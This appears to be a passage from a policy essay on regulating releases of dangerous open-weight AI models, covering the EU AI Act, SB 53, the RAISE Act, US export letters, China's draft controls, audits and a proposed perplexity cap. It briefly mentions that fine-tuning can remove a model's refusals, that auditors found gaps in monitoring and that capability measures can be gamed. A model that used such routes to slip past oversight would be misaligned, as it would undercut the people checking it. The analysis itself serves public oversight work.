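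The developer of a model with systemic risk must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion, enough to affect a decision about release.

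The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, this power is useful mainly before publication. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a US government report, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B. The French company Mistral released that model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

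The Act does not name a level of ability at which weights must stay private. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply, lets its signatories define which risks are acceptable and commits them not to release a model that exceeds those limits. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code emphasises safeguards before release and warnings to companies that build on the model, because developers can hardly monitor open models after release. Mistral reportedly committed to the code, while Meta announced that July that it would not sign. A developer that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

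So a European developer still sets its own danger threshold. But unlike under a purely voluntary framework, a regulator can ask to see the evidence and fine the developer if that evidence is inadequate.

### Fines for breaking one's own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some frontier safety frameworks enforceable. A company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework and follow it. If it doesn't follow the framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law covers open weights because it counts letting other people copy or modify a model as deploying it.

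SB 53 also has an unusually firm baseline. It excludes the risk from information only if people can already find that information in a similar form outside AI models. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous release by pointing to earlier open models.

SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore does not stop a company from replacing its policy the day before a launch, as Meta did in April 2026. A $1 million penalty is also trivial for a company of Meta's size. A lawsuit might do more damage by bringing internal test results into court.

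New York came closer to banning dangerous releases. In June 2025 its legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that forbade releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. From January 2027 the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as a false statement or a missing report, and up to $3 million for later ones.

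### Export law fits weights better than access

In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of some advanced closed models on the American export control list. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum essay, criticises the rule for excluding any model whose weights were public. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to certain foreign customers, but it could have avoided this requirement by publishing them.

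The rule never had any effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. The US Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim rule about AI chips, formally rescinds the earlier rule and confirms that nobody had enforced it.

Thirteen months after that announcement, the same administration used export law to make Anthropic suspend two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the "is informed" letter it used, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence from that moment on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department does not publish these letters and has often sent them to chip companies, usually about particular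 customers. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign person in the world.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. The department had said in three advisory opinions, the last in 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. The courts may therefore never settle the question, just as they never settled it for encryption code.

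An open release would avoid much of that difficulty, because the weights would cross the border. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the "cleanest fit" for export control, since they are the actual technology. In principle, the Commerce Department could send a letter to an American developer that was about to publish a dangerous model. The department would have to learn of the release in time, and the developer would probably object on free-speech grounds. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. Such protections usually include a quick decision and access to a court, but a secret letter guarantees neither.

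### China's automatic licence

China would treat the publication of weights as an export but approve it almost automatically. On 16 October 2026, its government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The proposal would ban exports of AI systems that generate and alter malicious software, and require a licence for those that help find software flaws. The licensing rules would also cover models with more than two trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

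A commerce ministry spokesperson said, in answers carried by the state news agency Xinhua, that a company open-sourcing a listed AI technology could get an automatic licence and in most cases export as soon as it declared the release. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, or access to a model through an app or over the internet.

This leaves a gap in the most dangerous case. Licences, automatic or not, apply only to technology on the restricted list, and malware generation is on the prohibited list. A general model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can write attack code, although Moonshot did not build it for that purpose. Officials could presumably forbid the release of such a model if they classed it as a malware generator, but it would get an automatic licence if they classed it as simply a large model.

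The two-trillion-parameter limit is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, so a Chinese company could have published a model of that size without crossing the limit. The ministry also plans to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced. A model that can help someone attack a power grid does not become safer because a better one exists, so this plan makes sense for protecting a commercial lead but not for preventing harm.

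The controls were still a draft when consultation closed on 15 November. In the meantime, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026) required companies to register exports of the listed technologies, including licences for foreign use. During that period, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly three trillion parameters. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is letting developers release open models while making clear that it can stop them. Officials now grant licences automatically but could later refuse them.

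### What became of watching and waiting

The NTIA's July 2024 report, which President Biden requested in an executive order, is the fullest American plan for deciding when to restrict open weights. The agency concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

It therefore recommended that the government first collect evidence, compelling developers to submit to audits if necessary, and develop risk indicators and thresholds. The government would then evaluate the evidence, partly by measuring how long open models took to match closed ones. If the risks had grown enough, it would act, for instance by restricting access to models.

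NTIA itself recognized the main weakness of this plan, which is that evidence that could justify a restriction might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models. The government could later lift a restriction, but nobody could undo a release, so the usual argument that waiting keeps options open is weaker here. Waiting was still reasonable in 2024, when the evidence of added risk was weak and the benefits of open models were visible, but it depended on someone setting the thresholds before they were needed.

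President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but others still carry out parts of the plan. Independent researchers track the lag between open and closed models. Government testers examined Kimi K3 in 2026, but their findings do not trigger any action.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI models. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that classified tests of hacking ability will determine which models count as "covered", and that developers can voluntarily give the government access 30 days before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the resulting framework covers only closed models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that, under its terms, nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after release.

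It makes sense not to restrict weights that are already public, but leaving open models out of the tests before release is much harder to justify. The government could still act against Fable 5 after its launch, whereas it can act against an open model only in those 30 days before release. One defence is that open models trail closed ones by some months, so tests of closed models give early warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. That warning would be useful if officials had decided how to respond to it, but they have not.

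In August, officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open weights (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). As of October, the government had still not published the framework, and it remained unclear which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Outsiders cannot check a secret threshold, so the framework fails the first of the four tests even for closed models.

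### Auditors and release by tiers

On 29 September 2026 several leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know what to check.

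Auditors who can see unpublished results may notice problems that a public report leaves out, as METR did with Anthropic's monitoring. But auditors will have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, which will hire them. The accord is also voluntary, so a court would not punish a company for overruling its auditor. Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose models matter most to the open frontier, are not among the six.

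Past open releases show the need for some outside check. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta published its Llama 4 models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. One company can publish, after minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel accept that OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss was sensible, but object that the company compared the result with a baseline that changes over time and judged it without external oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

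Under one tiered proposal, developers would have to meet stricter conditions before publishing the weights of more capable models. Above some level of capability, only verified users with approved purposes would get the weights, much as researchers get restricted access to medical databases. The standards could begin as voluntary agreements among companies and later become law.

This structure is sound and would not restrict most models. However, the proposal does not specify the levels or who would set them, which is the hard part. Verified users in the top tier could also leak the weights, as someone did with Meta's first LLaMA model.

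Hosting a model before releasing its weights avoids that risk during the trial. Meta did this with Muse Spark 1.2. In a stricter version, outside testers would retrain the model as an attacker would, but on the developer's machines, and publish their findings some weeks before the weights are released. The delay would be a small burden on the developer compared with a ban. It would protect the public only if a bad result could stop the release, and under Meta's policy, Meta's own executives decide whether to stop it.

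### A limit the laboratories would share

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

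Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of N words and, just before each one, gives the word that actually comes next a probability pᵢ. Its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

and a lower figure is better. If three successive words had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity would be 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

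A limit of this kind would meet several of the conditions for a believable promise. It is a number, a laboratory can calculate it with little computation during training, and it does not depend on the model's refusals, which a user could later remove. Everyone would have to test on the same text, which would have to stay secret so that no model could train on it.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. For example, the two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro that Moonshot compared might well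 have had almost the same perplexity on ordinary text despite their different hacking scores.

The proposal would also affect open and closed developers differently, because only a company that hosts its model can count filters and monitoring as safeguards. A shared limit that required strong safeguards could in practice keep all the most capable models closed, which would commercially benefit companies that sell access.

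Competition law exists partly to prevent rivals from making such agreements. If three car makers agreed to hold back a better engine, their customers would have a good case against them. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. The suit may fail because it concerns statements rather than a signed pact, but it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even talking about a joint halt.

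Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough to let companies share test methods. An agreement not to release a product is much closer to what antitrust law forbids, and companies would face less legal risk if a government imposed the limit on all of them.

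The table sets out what each device would mean for a developer about to publish weights.

| Device | Who decides the line is reached | Who can halt a release | Cost of a breach | Covers open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, subject to the Commission | The Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes, with full duties at systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes |
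| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer | Nobody | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Yes |
| American export letter | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Export-law penalties | Untried |
| American testing framework | The government, by classified tests | Nobody, formally | None | No |
| China's draft controls | Commerce ministry | Commerce ministry | Trade-law penalties | Yes, with automatic licences |
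| White House Accord | The company, advised by its auditor | The company | Mainly reputation | Only for its signatories |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

### The dispute over binding thresholds

Opponents of a binding threshold argue that legislators would set it too early and in the wrong place. A law based on OpenAI's fears in 2019 would have banned GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless, and the 40-bit limit on encryption left ordinary users exposed for years. Legislators can reduce this danger by tying the threshold to test results and setting a review date, but some of the danger would remain, since even Anthropic found its own biological tests too ambiguous to support a halt.

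A second objection is that a ban on strong open models would leave a few companies in control of strong models and give officials a power they could abuse. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but he asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The letter to Anthropic arrived days later. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities, and that the defence secretary, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the order.

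That episode is at least as good an argument for a law. No statute set out when the government could stop a model, but it stopped one anyway, in secret and without stating a standard. Anthropic said at the time that any power to block a model should be exercised through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (AP, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). After a serious attack that used an open model, officials would probably improvise again. Petropoulos and his co-authors fear that a single such misuse could end openness, so supporters of open weights may gain more than they lose from a narrow rule agreed in advance.

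The objection about foreign releases is the hardest to answer. According to an essay in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China and would lead universities, start-ups and governments elsewhere to build on Chinese models. This looks right for now. The best open model is Chinese, so attackers could already download most of what an American ban would withhold.

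That is an argument against a ban by one country, but not against testing. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but says there is no reason to exempt their developers from reducing foreseeable risks. The same duty could apply to any company that offers a model in a large market, wherever it trained the model. Europe's law already works this way. A foreign developer could ignore such a law and post the weights anyway, but it would risk losing its paying customers in that market.

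China's draft also weakens the assumption that Chinese developers will always publish whatever Americans withhold. AsiaOne reports that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. It also reports that the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026, with a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments are worried about AI that can attack critical infrastructure, which makes hacking the most likely subject for a shared threshold. Open models are also advancing faster in hacking than in other dangerous capabilities, so an agreement that took two years to negotiate would probably come after the release of the models it was meant to stop.
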